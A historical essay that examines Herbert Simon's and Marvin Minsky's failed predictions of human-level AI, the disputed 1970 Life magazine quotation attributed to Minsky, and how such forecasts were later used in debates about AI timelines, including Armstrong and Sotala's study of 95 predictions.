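# Simon's and Minsky's Failed AI Forecasts and Their Use in Debates about AI Timelines

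## Simon's forecasts, 1957 to 1965

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) and Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) were two of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the quotation was made up. Neither forecast came true on time, and the two have since become the standard examples of expert overconfidence about AI, though how much they prove depends first on what each man said.

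Both are usually read as timeline forecasts, meaning forecasts of when human-level AI will exist. Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can do. Older texts call this "AI", and newer ones call it "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "HLMI" (high-level machine intelligence). A forecast that a computer will win at chess by some date is not a timeline forecast in this sense. Simon made forecasts of both kinds.

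Simon came to computers from political science and economics, where he had argued that people and firms rarely find the best option and settle for one that is good enough. That work won him the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics. In the early 1950s, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, he saw Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw using a computer to superimpose pictures of planes on a map. The machine was handling symbols and not just numbers, which Simon told Stewart (1994), in *OMNI INTERVIEW*, sounded a lot like thinking to him. The three men later wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, treated a problem as a gap between a present state and a goal. For example, if the goal is to reach an airport 20 miles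 away, a taxi can close the gap, but getting a taxi requires a telephone call, which becomes a new goal, and so on. Minsky, a mathematician by training, helped to found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Historians usually date AI research from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. For the next fifteen years it mostly produced programs like Simon's, which were ingenious but small and limited to tidy problems. One played a fair game of checkers, and another proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar errors, according to Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. Expectations were much higher. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, suggests this was partly because some early researchers thought that finding the essence of great chess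 playing would also mean finding the core of human intelligence.

### The talk of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Newell, and it appeared in print the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations researchers worked on what the talk called well-structured problems, which one can state in numbers and solve by a known method, such as scheduling a production line. Most of what executives decide is nothing like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy is looking for words, and has no quantity to maximise. Simon's news was that computers could now make a start on ill-structured problems too, by means of heuristics: rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising options without guaranteeing an answer. He warned the audience that successful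 examples were still very few. Then he made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist, an economics blog, reprints:

- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
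- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon then made a claim without a date. He said that "in a visible future" the range of problems that machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". That is human-level AI or something very near it, but the claim is too vague to say by what year it should have come true. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote to the journal to object. According to Simon and Newell's reply (1958), *Letter to the Editor*, he thought the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and they answered each charge.

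The four dated predictions fell due in November 1967. The chess prediction is the easiest to judge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the forecast instead of ten. In 1994 Simon had already told Stewart that he was off "by a factor of four" and that the job would take 40 years, a revised forecast that turned out to be exactly right. He attributed the error to having expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came. Gobet reports in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that Deep Blue's victory both pleased and disappointed Simon. He thought it vindicated his prediction, but it relied mainly on brute force, and he had hoped for the selective, human-like search that was the subject of his talk.

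The theorem prediction also failed, though Simon counted it as a success. In 1994 he recalled predicting that a computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem". In the original prediction, the theorem also had to be new and the computer had to discover it. The Logic Theorist's theorems came from a book. The famous early case of a computer-assisted proof is the four-colour theorem (four colours suffice for any map), which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, nine years past the deadline. The conjecture was more than a century old, and people designed the proof and used the computer to check cases. Even so, the proof was controversial, as henry (1989) recalled in the newsgroup post *Computers in mathematical proofs*.

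Simon's prediction about music had already come true when he made it, at least by the test he applied in 1994. He told Stewart that he had played records of two computer compositions from the University of Illinois, the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and that they found the music aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music," he said. His prediction had, however, specified critics and "considerable aesthetic value". The *Illiac Suite* dates from 1955 to 1957, according to *Post 12 New People*, a history of early computers and their users. Its makers encoded the rules of counterpoint from an eighteenth-century textbook, had the computer generate notes at random, and kept those that obeyed the rules. In the talk where he made the prediction, Simon mentioned the Illinois computer's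 compositions and said that a competent judge had found them "aesthetically interesting", the same phrase he later used as proof of success.

Simon's remaining forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs by 1967. He held that a program that simulates human thought is itself a psychological theory, with the same standing as a system of equations in physics. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him and call this a bold claim for almost anyone else. Programs did become a respectable form of theory, but it is less clear that most theories took that form by 1967, and Simon himself allowed that one could quibble about "most". He counted three of his four forecasts as correct. A stricter judge would give him perhaps half a point for psychology and nothing for the other three.

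### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon also wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that ..." People quote this sentence as a timeline forecast. The four predictions above were not timeline forecasts.

Muehlhauser traces Simon's twenty-year forecast to 1960. It appeared that year in *The New Science of Management Decision*, a short book in the Ford Distinguished Lectures series, so its deadline was 1980. Writers usually cite Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which was a reprint, and so put the deadline at 1985, as AGIRecord, a website that logs predictions about AI, does.

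One could argue that Simon extended the forecast's deadline by five years when he reprinted the sentence in 1965. Machines missed both deadlines, but the forecast's original date slightly changes how Simon comes across. If he had first made it in 1965, he would seem stubborn for making a bolder forecast when his ten-year predictions had nearly run out with no computer chess champion in sight. But he made it in 1960, when those predictions still had seven years to go.

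A second essay from 1960, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", adds to the confusion because it describes the business world Simon expected in 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois 2002) discusses the essay at length. The twenty-year forecast, however, comes from the lectures.

In those lectures the sentence appears in the middle of a passage about jobs. Simon says that machines will "technologically" be capable of any work, but that "economically" people will go on doing much of it. He predicts that they will keep jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings: some manual work, the control of some machinery (such as earth-moving equipment), some problem solving that no one has reduced to a procedure, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. He also predicts that fewer people will do an organisation's daily work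 and more will maintain the system that does it.

### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo's economic principle of comparative advantage connects the two halves. Under this principle, each party should do the work at which it is relatively best, even if the other party is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 10 reports or make 4 repairs, and a person can do 1 of either. The machine is better at both, but the person should do the repairs, because a repair takes the machine as long as 2.5 reports and takes the person only as long as 1. If an office needs one repair in the next hour, and the person makes it while the machine writes, the office gets 10 reports and the repair. If the machine makes the repair instead, it has time to write only 7.5 reports and the person writes 1, so the office gets 8.5 reports and the repair, which is 1.5 fewer reports.

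Muehlhauser argues that, in context, it is not so clear that Simon's forecast was about human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage over machines in many areas.

This does not follow, because the person in the example keeps the repair job even though the machine is four times better at repairs. A list of jobs that people will keep is therefore compatible with machines that can do every job on the list better. Simon understood this. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, citing an early page of the 1965 book, gives his view that people and machines can both be fully employed "regardless of their relative productivity". His sentence about capability is therefore meant literally, since the sentences around it are about which jobs people will keep.

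One better reason for Muehlhauser's doubt is that "any work" is ambiguous. It may mean that a single machine could do any work a person can, which would be human-level AI, or only that people could build some machine for each kind of work. Simon's plural, "machines", fits either reading. A collection of specialised machines would satisfy the second, even if none of them had general intelligence.

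The other has to do with cost. Comparative advantage protects the person in the example only as long as machine time is scarce. *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* (2009) objects that if an affordable machine is dramatically better at a job, its owners will copy it until no human competitors remain. The person takes an hour to do a repair that the machine does in a quarter of an hour. If the machine costs $8 an hour to run and the office can have as many as it likes, no sensible employer will pay the person more than $2 an hour. Simon does not seem to have had such a world in mind. He may have been thinking of computers at 1960 prices, or of machines less capable than his sentence implies. The passage is weak evidence for the second possibility.

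### What failed, and what Simon said about it

The forecast failed on either reading. In 1980 no machine, and no collection of specialised machines, could do all human work. In a lecture from about 1985, *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, Simon himself described a field with only a few real-world applications, most of them quite recent. The strongest chess programs played at master level, but human masters and grandmasters still did as well or better. BACON, his program for finding scientific laws in data, had rediscovered Kepler's third law but had not yet found anything new. He blamed the slow growth of applications on small, slow computers and on sceptics, who made the work harder to fund and kept good students away.

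Robots were doing worst of all. Simon now said that professors were easier to automate than bulldozer drivers, because the eyes and limbs of mammals had evolved over some 400 million years and the parts of the brain that do abstract thinking over only a couple of million. In 1960 he had predicted that people would still operate bulldozers and other earth-moving equipment for economic reasons, although machines would by then be capable of doing so. A quarter of a century later people still did this work, but Simon's explanation was that machines could not yet do it.

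Simon's economic predictions in the passage proved fairly accurate, for a reason that counts against his technological ones. Langlois likewise thinks the predictions in the essay on the corporation hold up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI.

When Stewart asked Simon in 1994 whether he backed down on any of his predictions, he said no, except for the one about chess. In 1998, a year after Deep Blue's victory, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had first appeared. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon supplied the reference and added that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in the same position as in 1957, he would make the same predictions on the same grounds.

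But there, as in his remarks to Stewart, he was defending the 1957 predictions. He came closest to revisiting the twenty-year forecast at the end of the lecture of about 1985, where he said that AI would in time "encompass all of human cognition" and that its boundaries would grow "gradually, not suddenly". He did not mention that he had once given it twenty years, and he offered no new date.

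## Minsky and the Life magazine quotation, 1961 to 1997

Simon stood by nearly everything he had predicted, but Minsky said he never made the most famous forecast attributed to him. This section begins with other forecasts that nobody disputes he made.

In a 1961 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. Minsky was 33 then and died in 2016, so if he meant his own lifetime, the forecast covered 55 years and did not come true. But a forecast that something "may" happen is hard to get wrong, and if "our lifetime" includes the lives of people much younger than Minsky, the time is not up yet. In another 1961 statement, which appears in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he gave no deadline and put the world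 "on the threshold" of an era that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and might well dominate.

In 1967 Minsky made a bolder forecast, with no "may" to qualify it. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is usually 20 to 30 years, which puts the deadline somewhere between 1987 and 1997, later than that of Simon's twenty-year forecast. By 1982, according to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky was calling the AI problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". The forecast failed, as nothing close to what he predicted had happened by 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory.

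Minsky seems to have thought that AI needed better programs more than faster computers. In a panel discussion in 1961, he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. The 704 dated from the mid-1950s, and Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from the 2010s is 2.9 million times faster. If human-level AI depends on a new idea, it could be very near or very far off, because nobody can predict when someone will have that idea. On the same panel, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked Minsky how long everyone would have to wait and whether he himself would "live so long."

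Minsky was wary of sensational language. Electronics (1967), a trade magazine, reported that he generally avoided the word "robot" because it sounded like science fiction. He preferred to call the machine he was working on a "visually controlled manipulator".

### The first electronic person

On 20 November 1970 the popular magazine Life published a long article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a robot called Shakey. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range finder on top. A computer elsewhere in the building controlled it by radio. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Shakey* as the first mobile robot that could perceive its surroundings, make a plan and carry it out. It did this in half a dozen rooms that its builders had furnished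 with large painted blocks.

Darrach opens *Shaky, the first electronic person* with a demonstration. A young scientist types an instruction to push a block off a platform. The robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks in at each open door, and finds the platform in the fourth room. Its wheels cannot climb the step, so it fetches a ramp, pushes it against the platform, closes a gap at one corner, drives up and nudges the block off. Darrach got gooseflesh when he realised that the robot was "thinking the same thing I am thinking".

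The Life article then quotes Minsky as saying "with quiet certitude" that a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, meaning between 1973 and 1978. The machine could read Shakespeare, grease a car, "play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It would then educate itself, reaching "genius level" within a few months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky was therefore predicting both human-level AI and, well under two years later, AI far beyond any person.

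Darrach reports that he smiled at his own credulity and checked the claim with other AI researchers. Many thought Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but all agreed that such a machine would come. Darrach also mentions sceptics, most of whom he describes as engineers preoccupied with hardware. If the remark about 15 years was common among the people he spoke to, they were not typical of computer scientists. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

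A few pages later, Darrach reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year "crash attack" that autumn on getting a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert explained that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch. It is odd that Minsky would plan to spend two years on nursery rhymes if he expected a machine to be reading Shakespeare in as little as three.

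### Errors and an imaginary demonstration

Some of Darrach's mistakes are easy to check. He spells the robot's name "Shaky" throughout, although Muehlhauser found only "Shakey" in its makers' materials. He also calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". These mistakes show that he was careless, which is some reason to doubt the exact wording of his quotations but little reason to think he made any up.

Other errors are more serious. Darrach writes that Shakey, given the right devices and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, collecting rocks and laying plank bridges over crevices. The AI historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, comments that the robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Darrach also expected chess programs to "master the masters" in four or five years. Two years later, the SIGART Newsletter (1972), a bulletin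 for AI researchers, put the best program's rating at about 1500. Bobby Fischer's rating on the same scale was 2824.

The robot's reported speed of four miles an hour is also wrong, or at least very hard to believe. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, quoted in Kuipers and colleagues' article, estimates that Shakey probably covered less than a kilometre in its entire working life. At the reported speed, it would have covered a kilometre in a little over nine minutes.

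Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, told Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the early AI history *Machines Who Think*, that Darrach had spent a lot of time with the team and taken them in by seeming sincere. Darrach then described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was switching computers during his visits and "never demonstrated anything for him". Raphael also said that the article contained many "direct quotes that were imaginary or completely out of context". McCorduck reports that AI researchers felt they were victims of "outright lies", and in her book's table of contents she calls the coverage of Shakey "scurrilous publicity".

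Raphael was hardly neutral, but the technical record fits his story. Kuipers and colleagues date the change of computer to 1970 and say that a nearly complete rewrite of the software began at about that time. *1967*, a page about Shakey on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, summarises a chronology that Raphael published in 1976. In that chronology, the first version of the system was complete late in 1969 and the second by the end of 1971. Darrach's article came out between those dates.

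However, Darrach did not make up the trick with the ramp. The same page has SRI photographs, dated 7 October 1969, of Shakey getting up to a block on a raised floor to push it off. The typed instruction in the caption matches Darrach's except that it has "box" where he has "block". Darrach also wrote that the robot found its way by watching the baseboards, and Shakey's builders did use dark baseboards to correct its estimate of its position. So if Raphael's account is true, Darrach took a real feat, which he could have known from photographs, a film or somebody's description, and wrote it up as a scene he had watched. That is a serious fault in a reporter, but it is different from inventing the facts, and it suggests one way he might have treated Minsky's words.

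Raphael worked in California and Minsky in Massachusetts. Nothing in the quoted testimony shows that Raphael was present when Darrach talked to Minsky, so it is firsthand evidence only of Darrach's habits.

### Minsky's denial

Two historians report that Minsky protested. McCorduck writes that he was "so exercised" that he wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. Crevier writes that he "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Crevier was writing in 1993 and may have been following McCorduck, so the two reports may not be independent.

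The rebuttal itself is missing. In 2016 Muehlhauser listed among his open questions whether anyone still had a copy and what it contained. The passages he quotes from the two historians give none of its wording. Without the text, it is unclear exactly what Minsky denied. He may have written that he never said anything of the kind, or that he had said something like it but with different numbers, as a joke, or about a machine that could do only a few of the things on Darrach's list.

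Minsky's fullest denial in his own words appeared in 1997, in an interview that is the second chapter of Stork's *HAL's Legacy*, a book about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Muehlhauser reports, Minsky called the quotation "made up". He said that at the time he had "believed in realism", and he summed that up with a remark by John McCarthy, another founder of the field. McCarthy had said that if researchers worked really hard, they would have an intelligent system in "from four to four hundred years".

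Muehlhauser tried to trace this line and found nothing earlier than 1977. In an article from that year, McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project," he said, with the Einsteins coming first, and he thought it would take "five to 500 years". In 1978 he gave the same range for domestic robots. Minsky first appears in these sources in 1981, when he quoted McCarthy as telling a reporter "four to 400 years". The details changed as people repeated them. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a 1978 version that includes two Maxwells and five Faradays.

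McCarthy may well have been saying this for years before a journalist wrote it down. But he seems to have been more optimistic earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded his AI project at Stanford in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

In Minsky's case the evidence is stronger, because his 1967 forecast contradicts his recollection. Counted from 1970, "four to four hundred years" runs from 1974 to 2370. In 1967 Minsky was "convinced" that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation, or by about 1997, which excludes nearly four centuries of that range. He could have lost that much confidence between 1967 and 1970, but it seems more likely that in 1997 he was remembering what he had come to think by the late 1970s. *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on how to assess old forecasts, warns that people unconsciously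 edit their memories so that they seem to have been right all along. It recommends relying on what they wrote at the time and ignoring their later clarifications.

That is good advice about the "realism", but it doesn't refute Minsky's denial. Both historians report that he objected when the article came out, too soon for his memory to have changed in his favor. The advice also assumes that the forecaster wrote the forecast, and Darrach is the only person known to have written this one down.

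### Invented, distorted or regretted

Darrach may have made the forecast up. Raphael's testimony about imaginary quotations and the prompt denial both support this. But much of what Darrach quotes Minsky as saying sounds like him. Minsky was known for calling the brain a "meat machine", and in Life he says that it "happens to be made out of meat". More than twenty years later he told the science journalist John Horgan that people were "dressed up chimpanzees" who would soon build machines that could surpass them as scientists. Darrach probably did interview Minsky and came away with a fair idea of his views. This makes it less likely that he invented the forecast from nothing, though it doesn't show that the numbers were Minsky's.

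It is also possible that Minsky said it, meant it and regretted it. He had made bold forecasts before. He also had a motive for disowning the article even if it was accurate, because Darrach quotes him complaining that the people at the Pentagon, who paid for most AI research, did not understand how dangerous it was. But if he meant it, he had brought his 1967 forecast forward by between nine and 24 years while struggling with "Mary Had a Little Lamb". He also disowned the new forecast before it had time to fail.

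The remaining possibility is that Minsky said something and Darrach printed it without the joke or the conditions. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls that before he met Minsky in 1993, a former associate of Minsky's pleaded with him not to take advantage of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate told Horgan to ask whether Minsky meant a remark, and said "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it". At the meeting, Minsky said that consciousness was a "trivial" problem he had already solved. He also called Horgan a racist for distinguishing machine science from human science, and Horgan looked for signs of irony in his face and found none. So the "quiet certitude" that Darrach described does not rule out a joke. Darrach also noticed that Minsky was smiling after the line about meat.

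An undated interview shows how easily a partial quotation of Minsky could mislead. Afflictor's blog post *Could You Get Machines To The Point Where They Can Deal With The Intangibles Of Humanness?* reprints an exchange in which someone asks Minsky how far away a jealous machine is. He answers, "We could be five minutes from it, but it would be so stupid that ..." A reporter who quoted only the first clause would have had a sensational forecast in Minsky's own words.

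Another of the Life quotations may have been altered in a similar way. Darrach has Minsky say that if computers got control, and if we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". American Heritage has him saying around 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". The American Heritage version looks like a garbled copy of the line in Life to which somebody added a deadline, though Minsky may have used the joke twice.

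Distortion is the most likely of the three explanations, because it accounts for both the familiar tone of the quotation and the vehemence of the denial. Invention is quite possible, given what Darrach did with the demonstration. The least likely explanation is that Minsky soberly expected human-level AI by 1978, but people assume this when they cite the Life quotation as his forecast. His 1967 forecast would be a better one to cite, because he published it himself, its deadline was 1987 at the earliest, and it was wrong.

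## How the forecasts became standard evidence, 1965 to 2015

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, used Simon's predictions as evidence against AI two years before they fell due. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for RAND, quoted all four of the ten-year predictions from the 1957 talk and compared them with what programs could do. Dreyfus hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967 "to measure their vision against reality".

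Dreyfus found his best material in chess. The program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had played only a handful of games, all of them poor, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Yet the reputation of chess programs kept improving. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told a symposium that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook reply until some way into the middle game. Dreyfus called such claims "intellectual smog". He also found a forecast whose deadline had passed without its coming true. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later.

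Dreyfus attributed the disappointing results to a limit of digital computers. He believed that none could reproduce certain forms of thought that people rely on, such as a vague awareness of the whole chessboard and a tolerance for ambiguity. But people who rejected his philosophy could still cite the failed predictions, which may be why the predictions spread more widely than the philosophy.

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He did not try to defend the chess prediction, whose deadline had passed two months earlier. He pointed out that Dreyfus had accused Simon of keeping quiet about the difficulties, but had not directly criticised him for optimism. Dreyfus had also charged that a 1962 article gave the impression that the prediction had almost come true. According to Papert, the article described an experiment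 in which people, without a computer, followed a set of rules for finding checkmates. Four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon published a frank account of how mediocre chess programs were, and Dreyfus quoted it himself a few pages after accusing them of silence. Papert also reported that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press.

Papert seems to be right about the concealment. That does nothing for the prediction, which was still wrong.

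Dreyfus returned to the predictions in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), after their deadline had passed. He complained that their tenth anniversary had gone unnoticed, and wrote that the computer was still "at best a class C amateur" at chess. This time he listed three of the predictions and left out the one about music, which Simon later counted as a success.

In the same introduction, Dreyfus wrote that Darrach's Life article quoted "several distinguished computer scientists" as predicting a machine of average human intelligence in "from three to fifteen years". Darrach did not attribute that range to anyone. Dreyfus seems to have combined Minsky's supposed forecast of three to eight years with the "give us 15 years" that Darrach heard from other researchers. He also credited a whole group with words that Darrach had attributed to Minsky alone. Within two years, the Life quotation was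 circulating in an altered form, without Minsky's name.

Dreyfus attributed to Minsky the 1967 forecast that AI would be substantially solved within a generation, and he gave a reason to doubt it. Five government agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and in 1966 a report for the National Academy of Sciences concluded that there was no prospect of a useful system. A machine with general intelligence would need the same understanding of language that translation requires. This was a better argument than citing Simon's failed forecasts, because it addressed the problem Minsky expected to solve.

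### From scorecard to warning

A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books wondered how much this ageing material mattered. The reviewer wrote that even if the early chess predictions had been wildly overoptimistic, hearing about another program's defeat was not very interesting.

The argument from past failure is that today's forecasts of early human-level AI deserve little trust because earlier experts made similar forecasts and were wrong. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, used a version of it in 1983 when he reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books. The book, by Feigenbaum and the historian McCorduck, described a Japanese plan to build machines that could reason and understand speech. Weizenbaum asked what computer enthusiasts had boasted of before, decided that "one example will do", and quoted the claim about the "visible future"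 from Simon's 1957 talk. He wrote that, by Simon and Newell's standards, there was not much left for the Japanese to do. However, one undated claim is weak evidence of how often such boasts fail.

AI researchers had a more practical reason to worry about overclaiming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a record of a panel discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing a "deep unease" among colleagues who had worked in AI for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and that this would "eventually result in disaster". The disaster was called an "AI winter". Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, as it stood in 2014, describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, sponsors cut their funding and serious research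 stops. McDermott wanted researchers to prevent this by disciplining themselves.

According to the same article, Minsky and Roger Schank warned the 1984 meeting about runaway enthusiasm. Schank was on the panel, but Minsky is not among the five panellists McDermott and colleagues list, so if he gave the warning, he probably did so elsewhere at the meeting. It would fit the more cautious view he had taken by 1982.

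Readers could check at least one of the examples in histories of AI, because McCorduck and, in 1993, Crevier both reported Minsky's protest against the Life article. *AI prediction case study 2*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, quotes Crevier's judgment that time had proven "the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments".

By 2001, Simon's and Minsky's forecasts were being cited together. Brey (2001), writing about Dreyfus, put Simon's twenty-year forecast, which had a deadline of 1985, next to the forecast Minsky made in 1967. This pairing does not depend on the *Life* quotation.

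### Ninety-five forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to find out how forecasters usually perform by counting predictions, since a few quotations cannot show this. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, which studied risks from advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Singularity Institute had paid for a literature search in which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, including 95 timeline forecasts. The collection is usually called the MIRI dataset.

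Few of the 95 came in a convenient form, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- If the source collected several experts' opinions, he took the median expert's.
- If the forecast was only about partial AI, or about superintelligence, he took its date without adjusting it.

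Armstrong put the data online and encouraged readers to work out their own dates. He admitted that he had used judgement to interpret phrases like "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. He also mentioned that one of the forecasts was his own 2007 prediction of AI for 2207, which he no longer stood by.

Before looking at the numbers, Armstrong and Sotala gave reasons to expect bad forecasts. Psychologists have found that experts judge better when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether each judgement was right. People who forecast human-level AI have almost none of these advantages. No such machine has ever existed, and most forecasters will wait decades to learn how accurate they were. The only clearly favourable feature Armstrong and Sotala found was that people expect and allow errors.

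Simon's 1957 predictions had a deadline and he lived to see it, so he had more feedback than most forecasters. He still gave himself a score of three out of four, and feedback helps a forecaster little if he grades his own predictions generously.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is progress through effort and money, from insight. People can predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, for example, but their makers' announced dates are seldom ridiculous. Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. A forecast that treats AI as grind therefore needs an argument that no new insight is necessary, but Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left this argument out.

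The data seemed to bear out their expectations, as the dates ranged so widely that gaps of fifty years were common. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). One popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work sound relevant but too far off for anyone to prove it wrong during the forecaster's career. Another theory, the Maes-Garreau law, says that people predict AI for the end of their lives, in time to save them from death. This theory fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

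Fifteen forecasts had already failed, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead these forecasts reached and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the other graphs. They thought it "not unlikely" that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

This is a quantitative version of the argument from past failure, and it is better than Weizenbaum's single example. But 15 is a small sample, and they compared the graphs by eye. Recent forecasts could also still be right despite the similarity. If everyone since 1960 had said "twenty years" and human-level AI arrived in 2032, the forecasts from 2012 would be exactly right, but they would look the same on the graph as those from 1960 and 1980, which would be badly wrong.

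### Where Simon and Minsky fit

Armstrong and Sotala name neither Simon nor Minsky in their text. Early in the introduction they write that people have declared AI everything from impossible to "just around the corner", and they cite Darrach's article for the second view. The citation is accurate in a limited sense, because they say that journalists as well as scientists made such claims, and Darrach was a journalist. But his article attributes the forecast to Minsky, whose denial they don't mention.

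Armstrong's rule converts the Life quotation's range of 1973 to 1978 into a single year. The midpoint, 1975.5, rounds down to 1975, which was only five years ahead.

Simon's "within twenty years" is one of the awkward phrases because it can be read as an end date or as a range. As an end date it gives 1980 if one counts from 1960, or 1985 if one counts from the reprint, as *Timeline of AI timelines* does. Either way the forecast is twenty years ahead, in the middle of the 16-to-25-year band. If one reads it as a range that starts at once, the midpoint is only ten years ahead and the forecast falls outside the band. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, raises the same problem in its description of the data, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. People who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably don't disagree by 50 years, but Armstrong's method could make it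 look as if they did. The end date is the more natural reading of Simon's forecast, because he was saying what machines would be able to do by then.

So Simon's forecast fits the twenty-year habit, but the Life quotation, even if it were genuine, would be an example of something rarer and more extreme. Minsky's own 1967 forecast fits the habit better than the quotation does. The midpoint of its range, 1987 to 1997, is 1992, which is 25 years ahead and just inside the band.

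### Readers and a sequel

The LessWrong thread about the paper, also called *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, was friendly, but one reader thought the criticism of the experts was weak. He suggested that the experts might be converging on a date around 2040 and that the non-experts were sensibly copying them. Someone who knew the data replied that forecasters hardly ever cited each other and that he saw no sign of a consensus. The reader answered that people can influence each other without leaving citations. Another participant remembered that many of the non-experts had based their forecasts on what experts said. If so, similar answers from the two groups would not show that expertise was worthless.

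A more sceptical commenter predicted that AI would continue its "proud tradition of failing", and compared AI researchers with the nuclear fusion enthusiasts of the 1970s. That goes well beyond what Armstrong and Sotala argued in their paper. They wanted people to be much less certain about any AI date, which should mean giving more weight to surprisingly early dates as well as to late ones.

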